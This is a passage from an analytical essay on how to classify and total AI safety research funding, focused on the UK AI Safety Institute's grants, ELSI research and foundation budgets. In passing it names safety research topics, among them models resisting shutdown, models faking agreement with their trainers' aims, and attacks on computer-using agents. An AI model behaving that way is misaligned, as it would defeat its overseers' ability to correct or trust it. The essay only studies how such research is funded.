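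It is harder to settle whether the programme passes the purpose rule. The institute was interested in frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, and wanted to address "critical risks before they become severe harms". But it asked for research on the next two to five years and was less interested in highly advanced capabilities that might take much longer to arrive. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024) describes AI safety as protecting society from present and future harms arising from AI, which is roughly the inclusive rule.

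### How the institute chose 20 projects

The first phase opened in October 2024. It was worth £4 million, and the institute expected to support about 20 projects with up to £200,000 each, according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. The other £4.5 million was to follow in later phases.

Two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, ran the reviews. The AI Safety Institute made the final decision, according to its *Systemic AI Safety Grants*. External reviewers cut more than 300 applications to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the institute picked 20, so fewer than 7 percent of applicants won a grant.

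The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists all 20 projects and their leaders but not the amount each received. Twenty grants at the £200,000 ceiling would total £4 million, the advertised sum, so the projects cost less than that if any team received less than the ceiling.

One of the 20 closely resembles the TRAILS study of local government in Maryland and Washington, D.C. Researchers at Cambridge and Anglia Ruskin University are studying how local authorities in England can put ethical principles for AI into practice. The UK government published around 50 guidelines, frameworks and policy documents on the subject between 2018 and 2024, but the team thinks they lack guidance on implementation. The researchers planned to analyse those documents, check whether councils know about them and consider them relevant to urban planning, and then examine cases where councils use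 language models in planning. The University of Cambridge's *Advancing ethically informed socio-technical safety of AI systems in the public sector* describes the intended result as an "ethics-first" governance framework.

The Cambridge project is plainly ELSI research, but the British government paid for it from a safety budget, while the White House listed TRAILS as ELSI. A world total that followed each government's own label would include the work involving English councils and leave out the work involving American ones.

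A team at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, studied how people use AI to spread disinformation during emergencies. The systemic safety programme funded the work, which included an analysis of the June 2025 conflict between Israel and Iran (Stockwell, 2025, *Meta Oversight Board Submission Nov 2025*). The team found AI-driven information threats in at least 15 major crises between July 2024 and December 2025 (Poland Insight, *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*). Its main recommendation was that the government write an AI-specific crisis response strategy with clear protocols (Horton, 2026, *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*).

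The purpose rule doesn't clearly include or exclude this project. The project's title mentions "the risk of public disorder", and a riot after a terror attack is a severe harm. But anybody can already use the tools involved, so the classification depends on whether an analyst thinks today's image and text generators are advanced enough.

Some of the projects look much more like technical safety research. Adel Bibi and colleagues at Oxford are developing ways to test AI agents that operate a computer for their users, such as by sending emails or making bank transactions. They want to find where these agents are vulnerable to attack, and to work towards certifying and defending them. Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience* also describes a more unusual grant that combines computer science and moral philosophy. The roboticist Nick Hawes and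 the philosopher Ruth Chang plan to build software that helps people with life-changing decisions by recognising when a choice is hard and structuring it around what the person values.

Technical work doesn't automatically meet the technical-only rule, either. Researchers at Imperial College London are developing methods to keep data confidential while a model processes it. c3infer's *Compartmentalized, Confidential, and Certified AI Inference* describes research on protected areas of a computer's hardware, and on letting separate protected programs share memory under strict controls. This is computer security, and much of it would be equally useful for software that doesn't involve AI, such as a payroll system. In the US accounts it might well have been classified under cyber security and privacy instead of AI.

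Here is how the five projects fare under the three rules, judged by their announced aims:

| Project | Method | Technical-only rule | Purpose rule | Inclusive rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI in English local government | Document analysis, study of councils' awareness, case studies | No | No | Yes |
| Disinformation in crises | Analysis of real crises, policy recommendations | No | Doubtful | Yes |
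| Safety of computer-using agents | New tests, search for weaknesses, certification | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI and hard choices | Philosophy, and building decision-support software | Partly | No | Yes |
| Confidential AI processing | Hardware and software security | Doubtful | No | Yes |

The Oxford agents have a "No" in the purpose column because the researchers described the risks of software that companies already use at scale. This may surprise people who work on AI safety, since a foundation worried about catastrophe could easily fund the same tests.

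### What the first phase adds to a total

All 20 projects can be roughly sorted using their titles and the institute's short descriptions. Six look clearly technical, including three on how AI agents cooperate or compete. Five look clearly social, including a University of Nottingham project on investigating AI safety incidents and another on AI risks in the workplace. The remaining nine are mixed or too unclear to place. The title of one Edinburgh project, "Artificial intelligence Enabled Guide for Investment Strategies", could equally describe a commercial product.

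| Counting rule | Projects counted | Sum if every grant reached £200,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical-only rule | 6 to 15 | £1.2 million to £3.0 million |
| Purpose rule, by the researchers' aims | 0 to 4 | £0 to £0.8 million |
| Purpose rule, by the institute's aims | Up to 20 | Up to £4.0 million |
| Inclusive rule | 19 or 20 | £3.8 million to £4.0 million |

The four possible projects in the second row are the disinformation study and the three studies of groups of AI agents. Agents that learn to collude without anyone intending it could be a severe risk or a pricing problem in telecoms, and a title doesn't show which the researchers meant.

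The technical-only figure is higher than the call for proposals would suggest. The institute had ruled out research on models, yet at least six of the 20 projects it chose test or change AI systems. This is mostly because it treated the way AI agents interact with each other and with the world as a property of the wider system, which made experiments on agents eligible but not work such as fine-tuning a single model for accuracy.

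### After the renaming

On February 14, 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The new name was meant to reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. In the same announcement, Kyle said the institute's work wouldn't change.

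Ten days later he told Parliament that the institute's staff had always had these priorities (Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*). That is hard to reconcile with the grants programme. The institute had suggested that applicants study problems such as emergency services whose AI tools reinforce societal biases, and transport systems with built-in biases that affect access to services. Fortune (2025) also noted that the institute had worked on societal issues before the change.

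Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects people and society, told The Independent he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly removed bias from the AI Security Institute's scope (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). He warned that a range of harms might go unaddressed and said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for them.

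The institute announced the 20 winners of the first round of grants under its new name. They included the Cambridge team, one of whose members lists discrimination among the risks of AI in the public sector. This is weak evidence of the institute's new priorities, because applicants had submitted their proposals by late November 2024, well before the name change.

The programme seems to have faded after its first phase, which the institute had planned to use to find promising directions for larger grants in a second. The AI Security Institute's *Grants*, a page from around spring 2025, lists the systemic safety window as closed, with 20 projects under way, and mentions no second phase. It gives more space to a new scheme, the Challenge Fund, which opened on March 5, 2025, and offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project.

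The new fund's four priorities are safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience, according to My Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund*. Societal resilience could cover much of what the institute used to call systemic safety. The other three are mostly technical, so social research now shares a budget with technical work.

It is unclear whether the institute ever spent the other £4.5 million on systemic safety. A safety total that includes the full £8.5 million announced in 2024 therefore counts money that was promised but may never have been spent. The announced sum is more than twice the budget of the only phase known to have produced grants.

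By late 2026 the AI Security Institute described its research as monitoring AI development, evaluating risks to national security and public safety, and advancing safeguards, alignment and control. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes an additional £120 million for the institute, 30 times the budget of the first phase of the systemic safety grants.

The Treasury put that £120 million under the heading "AI Security", along with £165 million for biosecurity and £130 million for two cyber defence projects, for a total of £415 million. The total includes £65 million for monitoring biological threats and developing medical countermeasures to dangerous pathogens, which is useful work but isn't necessarily AI research.

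Outside the heading, the Treasury announced £10 million a year to understand how AI will reshape jobs and industry. The institute had treated the labour market as a systemic safety topic two years earlier, and the work it funded included training union workers about AI's risks. An analyst who went by the headings would count vaccine development as safety funding in 2026, but not research on AI and employment. The Treasury wrote the headings for a budget announcement and did not present them as a way to account for research.

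### The same government's "responsible AI" money

British researchers in ethics and social science can also apply for funding elsewhere. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) explained that parts of his department other than the institute deal with bias. They do this through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports sociotechnical solutions to discrimination, and through work on AI assurance, which is about adopting AI safely and responsibly.

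The research councils support similar work under the name "responsible AI". UK Research and Innovation, the umbrella body for the councils, funds Responsible AI UK, a national network of researchers from many disciplines. One of its councils, the Arts and Humanities Research Council, funds BRAID (Bridging Responsible AI Divides), which brings the arts and humanities into the subject. Chang and Hawes's project on hard choices would fit in either programme, but it counts as safety in the government's terms because the AI Security Institute paid for it.

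The £8.5 million covers only the institute's own grants, so it leaves out both programmes. The Treasury's "AI Security" package doesn't list them either. Whether a project counts as safety funding depends on which programme the team applied to. The same umbrella body was involved in both kinds of funding, since two of its members ran the reviews for the systemic safety grants. The government also described those grants loosely, saying when it opened the first phase that they would keep the UK at the heart of research into "responsible and trustworthy AI development".

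The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that backs ambitious research, has also paid for social research as part of a safety programme, Safeguarded AI. It offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams from the economic, social, legal and political sciences to work on how society could adopt the systems the programme develops (Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*). That averages roughly £570,000 to £1.7 million per team, several times the ceiling for a systemic safety grant. These teams also have a better claim under the purpose rule than most of the institute's 20, because they would be working on a technology intended to make advanced AI safer.

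The Dutch research council still uses the older label. It funds ELSA Labs, where researchers work with companies, public bodies and citizens to study the ethical, legal and societal aspects of AI. The name comes from the European version of ELSI research. One of the labs works on military AI, a subject that a safety funder could easily support, but a search of Dutch funding for "AI safety" could miss it. One more country isn't enough to tell how common it is to label this research separately from AI safety.

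## Arguments for and against counting ELSI research

If AI liability research counts as safety when a foundation funds it, it seems inconsistent to exclude it when a government does. A law professor could send the same proposal to Coefficient Giving and to a government science agency.

The best reply is that the two funders choose differently, so their portfolios can differ even if both would fund a particular study. Coefficient Giving rejected governance proposals that were unlikely to have major relevance to catastrophe, so the liability studies it funds were selected for that relevance. A government's liability studies might deal with delivery robots, hiring software or a hospital's misdiagnoses.

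That is a good reason to sort public grants one by one, but not to leave out the whole ELSI category, which is what compilers usually do. Consistency isn't an argument for the bigger total either, because an analyst could also be consistent by removing every foundation's governance grants.

### Tests and the people who act on them

One argument for the larger total, which includes ELSI research, comes from system safety, a branch of engineering that has dealt with software in dangerous settings for decades. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) applies it to the International AI Safety Report, a report by 96 experts that concentrates on technical ways of reducing risk. Dobbe argues that safety belongs to a whole system, including the people who operate a model and the organisation around them, so a reliable model can still be part of an unsafe system. For example, a hospital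 could use a very accurate model on patients it was never meant for.

A hypothetical example shows why this matters for funding. Suppose a test finds 80 percent of the dangerous flaws in new AI models, and developers fix a quarter of those, or 20 percent of all the dangerous flaws. A perfect test would raise that share to 25 percent. Research that led developers to fix half of what the existing test finds would raise it to 40 percent.

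In its *RFI Response* (2022) to the White House, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute made a similar point about standards. NIST and others were writing voluntary AI standards, and the institute warned that getting companies to adopt them would be a separate challenge. It recommended certification schemes, which let outsiders see whether a company complies. It also wanted ELSI to be central to all AI work and not "tacked on as an afterthought". The institute focuses on catastrophic risk, so support for ELSI research isn't confined to people who study present harms.

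This argument has no clear limit. A safety test also depends on courts that enforce contracts and universities that train engineers, neither of which anyone would add to a safety total. A narrower version would count only research on institutions that have to apply a particular test or standard. It would probably include the Cambridge study of whether English councils use AI guidelines, but not the TRAILS analysis of how people express trust in AI.

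Studying an institution doesn't necessarily change it. Regulators ignored the genome programme's advice on discrimination, for example. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from past disasters, agrees with Dobbe that safety depends on people, organisations and incentives. But it criticises model-focused auditing and documentation as "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals" when nobody considers how they lead to safe outcomes. On that view, some governance research that foundations now count as safety would also need evidence that it improves safety.

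Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with nearly 130 partner organisations in 15 countries, argued for funding technical and sociotechnical research together. It was responding to a public request in April 2025 for advice on rewriting the 2023 national research plan (NITRD, *Comments received in Response To Request for Information*, 2025). Partnership on AI (2025) recommended keeping all nine of the plan's strategies and creating specific grants for ELSI research, including in NSF's social science directorate. It pointed out that poor working conditions for the people who prepare training data may lead to bad data, and so to unreliable or harmful models. A study of those workers could therefore find the cause of a technical failure.

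Partnership on AI argued for funding ELSI research, but that doesn't settle whether to count it as safety funding. It kept ELSI and safety as separate strategies, and put research on the reliability of AI agents under safety. One of its reasons for funding ELSI research was that addressing harms builds trust, which drives adoption and makes the United States more competitive. That may be true, but it would be odd to count a study as safety funding if it succeeds by increasing sales of AI. The organisation also does sociotechnical research itself, so it wasn't neutral about whether the field needs money.

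### Where AI ethics and AI safety research overlap

If ethics and safety researchers work on the same problems, a funding total that includes only one group's work is hard to defend. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined how much the two groups' work overlaps.

The study covered 3,550 papers, up to July 2025. The 1,770 ethics papers were the complete proceedings of two conferences, AIES and FAccT, since 2018. AI safety has no equivalent conferences, so the 1,780 safety papers came from an earlier collection, 35 organisations and some individual researchers. The authors used software to map the vocabulary of the titles and abstracts, then drew up lists of risks and remedies. One author read the titles and abstracts in random order and assigned each paper up to three categories from the lists. Every paper was classified twice, once with its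 own field's list and once with both fields' lists, which showed where ethics papers dealt with safety problems and where safety papers dealt with ethics problems.

The authors highlight seven kinds of risk that appear in both fields:

- AI systems that people can't interpret
- badly specified requirements
- unreliable benchmarks
- weak governance
- a lack of transparency about data
- data that changes after training
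- malicious use

The remedies overlap too, for example in methods for learning what people value and for explaining a model's decisions.

Ethics and safety researchers often want different things from the same topic. Ethics papers tend to treat explanations as a way to hold someone accountable when a system fails, while safety papers treat them as a way to prevent the failure. Ethics researchers often involve affected people in designing a system, which safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers monitor the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, a practice Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not find in the ethics papers. Some risks belong almost entirely to one field, such as algorithmic management of workers in ethics and self-improving AI in safety.

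They also found that the language of the two sets of papers has grown more similar over time, mainly because safety papers have become more like ethics papers. They caution that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more alike.

These findings support counting ELSI research on the shared problems more strongly than they support counting the rest. The sample of ethics papers excludes law and governance journals, where much ELSI research appears. The study also treats every paper as either ethics or safety and leaves out work that describes itself as sociotechnical AI safety, so its coverage is weakest for mixed projects, which are the hardest to classify. It does not examine funding, and lists the influence of funding on the divide as an open question.

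In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used a different method and found a much sharper division. They sorted 6,442 conference papers by keyword, and 44.6 percent matched only safety terms, 45.9 percent only ethics terms, and 9.5 percent both. More than 80 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. But 51 percent of authors with at least two papers had used both vocabularies. The fields may overlap more in the problems they study than in the words they use, in which case an analyst who searched for safety grants by keyword would miss many relevant ones.

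### What a wider total would hide

Most ELSI research concerns AI systems that people already use, and it may do little about severe risks. This fits the category counts from Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, whose ethics list contains about 4,140 pairings of a paper with a risk. Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity account for 49 percent of the pairings, and bias in automated decisions alone accounts for 843. Four governance risks, including gaps in liability and a lack of global coordination, account for 351, or about 8 percent. Malicious use accounts for less than 1 percent.

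However, the safety list looks similar. Of its 3,507 assignments, the most common risk, suboptimal modelling choices, accounts for 282. Nine risks that plainly concern severe harm, including weapons design, AI-assisted coups, resistance to being shut down and models that fake agreement with their trainers' aims, together account for 332, or about 9 percent. A different grouping would change these shares. But if ELSI research doesn't count because it is mostly about ordinary systems, much of the technical safety literature shouldn't count either.

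One could reply that technical lessons carry over better to more powerful AI. A method that catches errors in a small model may also work on a powerful one, whereas a study of one state's bail software is of little use for understanding an AI that resists shutdown. Institutional lessons might carry over too, since a county that has learned to suspend a faulty benefits system has a procedure for suspending the next one. Both claims are plausible but hard to test before the more dangerous systems exist.

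One compromise is to discount ELSI research instead of excluding it. People have proposed this for university work on transparency and robustness, which might still add up to a lot after a heavy discount because universities do so much of it. If an analyst counted ELSI research at 5 percent of its cost, $100 million of it would add $5 million to a safety total. At 20 percent it would add $20 million, and there is no obvious way to choose between the two rates.

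People who care mainly about present harms have their own reason to want separate figures. Roytburg and Miller describe the "distraction argument", that attention to unlikely catastrophes takes money and talent from people whom AI already harms. If that is right, the two kinds of research compete, and a combined total would hide which one is getting more money. They also describe a complaint from engineers that calls for justice or inclusivity are often too vague to build into a model. This is a fair reason to doubt that some ELSI research makes AI systems safer, though a legislator could use the same research without changing a model.

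Mixed institutes are also hard to count because they spend some of their money on teaching and outreach, such as the TRAILS summer camp. But philanthropic tallies include much similar spending. Field-building accounts for 43 percent of the money listed in the mid-2026 history of the field. Excluding the summer camp from a public total while counting fellowships in a philanthropic one would make public funding look smaller for no good reason.

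A more serious argument is that counting this research could make work on preventing catastrophe seem less neglected than it is. If NSF's $80 million to $120 million a year for trustworthy AI, from the 2018–2022 count, were added to the $111.2 million in the 2024 overview of safety funding, the total would roughly double. A donor might then conclude that such work had plenty of money, even though much of the addition would be for privacy, fairness and making ordinary systems robust.

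Leaving out ELSI research wouldn't fix that total, because the NSF count had no ELSI category to remove. Technical grants can inflate a safety total too. A total that is too narrow also misleads donors, by making the problem look more neglected than it is. The 2024 overview gave such a wide range for academia that an analyst who wanted to show neglect could choose the low end.

A reader who replied to that overview thought "AI safety" should mean a particular branch of research and development, plus supporting activities such as training and grantmaking. Governance research, computer security, activism and public policy also reduce the dangers of AI, but he considered it misleading to call all of this AI safety and suggested "AI risk mitigation" for the whole range.

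Applied consistently, his definition would exclude ELSI research from public totals and governance research, including most of CSET's work, from philanthropic ones. The obvious reply is that funders already use "safety" more broadly, and readers will continue to follow their usage. Funders also change their names for political reasons. The National (2026) reported that NIST's AI Safety Consortium had become the Artificial Intelligence Consortium to reflect new goals, including innovation and adoption. The objection is still useful because a donor who sees a figure for "AI risk mitigation" is less likely to assume that all the money went to alignment research.

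### How easily an aim can change

The purpose rule avoids many of these problems because it classifies research by its aim rather than by its label or academic department. However, researchers can tailor their stated aims to suit funders.

American climate research shows how quickly researchers can change the terms they use to describe their work. The number of NSF grants with "climate change" in the title or abstract fell from 889 in 2023 to 148 in 2025, according to an analysis in Government Executive's *At the National Science Foundation, 'climate change' is disappearing from proposals* (2026). This is an 83 percent fall, although the article reports 77 percent. NSF approved fewer climate grants under the Trump administration, but some researchers also switched to phrases such as "extreme weather", which became more common.

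One team applied to NSF in late 2024 to study how climate could affect farming in the Midwest, and its proposal included a line about talking to a diverse group of farmers. NSF liked the proposal, but the administration had changed by the time of the review, and NSF asked the team to remove the line and confirm that they would talk to "all American farmers". It then approved the grant. Government Executive also quotes an Agriculture Department scientist on a project for growing plants without soil. The project had little to do with climate, but it was given a climate label to satisfy the Biden administration and later lost its funding because of that label.

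A study that BMJ Group reported in December 2025 gives better evidence of rewording, because part of it followed the same grants from one year to the next. In 1,967 pairs of National Institutes of Health abstracts from 2024 and 2025, words associated with diversity disappeared at ten times the rate of other words. The study was observational, so it can't show why researchers made the changes. But a change in which projects the agency chose can't explain this drop, although it could partly explain the fall in climate grants.

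None of this research was about AI, but an AI grant could pass or fail in the same way. Suppose a team has $300,000 to interview 40 hospital managers about when staff overrule an AI system that ranks patients by urgency. If the aim stated in the abstract is to reduce errors in emergency departments, the purpose rule counts $0. The rule would count the full $300,000 for identical interviews if the stated aim were to learn how human control might fail when AI systems become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

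When few grants really qualify, small changes in wording change the total a lot, even if the research stays the same. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 grants, each worth $500,000, truly aim to reduce severe risks. The correct total is $25 million. If severe risk became fashionable and a tenth of the other 950 teams added a sentence about it, the purpose rule would count 145 grants, worth $72.5 million. If the next administration disliked the subject and half of the 50 teams removed their sentence, the total would be $12.5 million.

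A defender of the rule could judge a study's aim by the funder's reasons instead of the researchers' abstracts. This works fairly well for a foundation that spends its own money on preventing catastrophe and explains each large grant publicly, since it has little reason to invent an aim. It works less well for a government agency whose priorities change after an election. It also means the same study could count when one funder pays for it but not when another does, which was the original complaint about consistency.

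An analyst could apply a stricter test by checking whether any question, dataset or planned result in the research plan would change without the sentence about severe risk. The hospital study would fail with either abstract, because nothing in its plan would change. This test is probably the best version of the purpose rule, but it requires full proposals, and outsiders usually see only a title and an abstract.

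### The other two rules on unfamiliar money

The technical-only rule is easier to check, because an abstract usually shows whether the researchers test or change an AI system. But the rule produces strange results when applied to foundations' grants. It would remove 43 to 63 percent of the 2023 figures for technical and governance grants, depending on whether CSET's grants belong in them. It would exclude CSET but might include Open Philanthropy's grant to improve a mathematics benchmark, which measures what AI can do.

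The rule can also make a change of strategy look like a cut. A foundation might move $10 million from interpretability to research on international inspections because it thinks inspections will prevent more catastrophes for the same money. Its technical-only total would fall by $10 million, even though it would be trying just as hard to make AI safe and might be doing so more effectively.

Public funding creates the opposite problem for the inclusive rule, because governments pay for research on nearly every social effect of AI, from copyright disputes to jobs. Political changes could make an inclusive total even broader. In *Comments to OSTP and NITRD* (2025), a response to the same request that Partnership on AI answered, ITIF wanted each of the nine strategies to serve "the goal of enabling success" as well as the need to avoid failure. An ELSI programme designed this way might pay for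 studies of how to persuade doctors to adopt AI, and the inclusive rule would count them as safety because they are research on AI's social effects.

### The five cases under all three rules

The ranges below come from the earlier cases, and several depend on assumed splits because the funders don't publish the real ones.

| Case | Technical-only rule | Purpose rule | Inclusive rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
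| US federal AI accounts, $3,316.1 million requested for 2025 | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| TRAILS, $4 million a year | $0.8 million to $2.0 million with fractional counting | $0 by the researchers' aims | $3.2 million to $4.0 million |
| NSF grant count, about $800 million a year for AI, 2018–2022 | About $80 million to $120 million a year | Not measured | More than the technical figure, by an unknown amount |
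| Coefficient Giving, $400 million in 2025 | $176 million to $316 million | Up to $400 million | Unknown, because advocacy would come out and research from its other funds would go in |
| UK systemic safety grants, up to £4.0 million in the first phase | £1.2 million to £3.0 million | £0 to £0.8 million by the researchers' aims, up to £4.0 million by the institute's | £3.8 million to £4.0 million |
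| When public and philanthropic money are comparable | When analysts split mixed grants the same way on both sides | When analysts use the researchers' aims on both sides, or the funders' on both | When analysts search all foundations and remove advocacy and teaching from both sides |

Under the technical-only rule, an analyst could compare NSF's $80 million to $120 million a year with the $24.6 million that the mid-2026 history gives for philanthropic technical grants in 2023. NSF spent roughly three to five times as much, if its spending in 2023, a year after the count ended, was similar. The comparison is reasonable for technical work on making AI reliable, private, fair or safe, but poor for work on severe risks, because the philanthropic grants were selected for their relevance to those risks and most of NSF's weren't.

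Under the purpose rule, the foundations' total would probably be larger, but nobody has applied the rule to NSF's grants. The comparison has to use either funders' aims or researchers' aims for both sides, as the UK grants show. Coefficient Giving's $400 million reflects the funder's aims, so comparing it with the £0 to £0.8 million that reflects the British researchers' aims would understate the British share. The British figure based on the funder's aims is up to £4.0 million.

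The inclusive rule currently allows the fewest comparisons. An analyst could compare TRAILS with the UK grants, since both are public and publish lists of projects. Comparing either with philanthropy would require searching foundations that fund research on AI and civil rights, health or work but never appear in safety tallies. Until someone does that, comparing an inclusive public total with a list of safety funders will make governments look more generous than they are.
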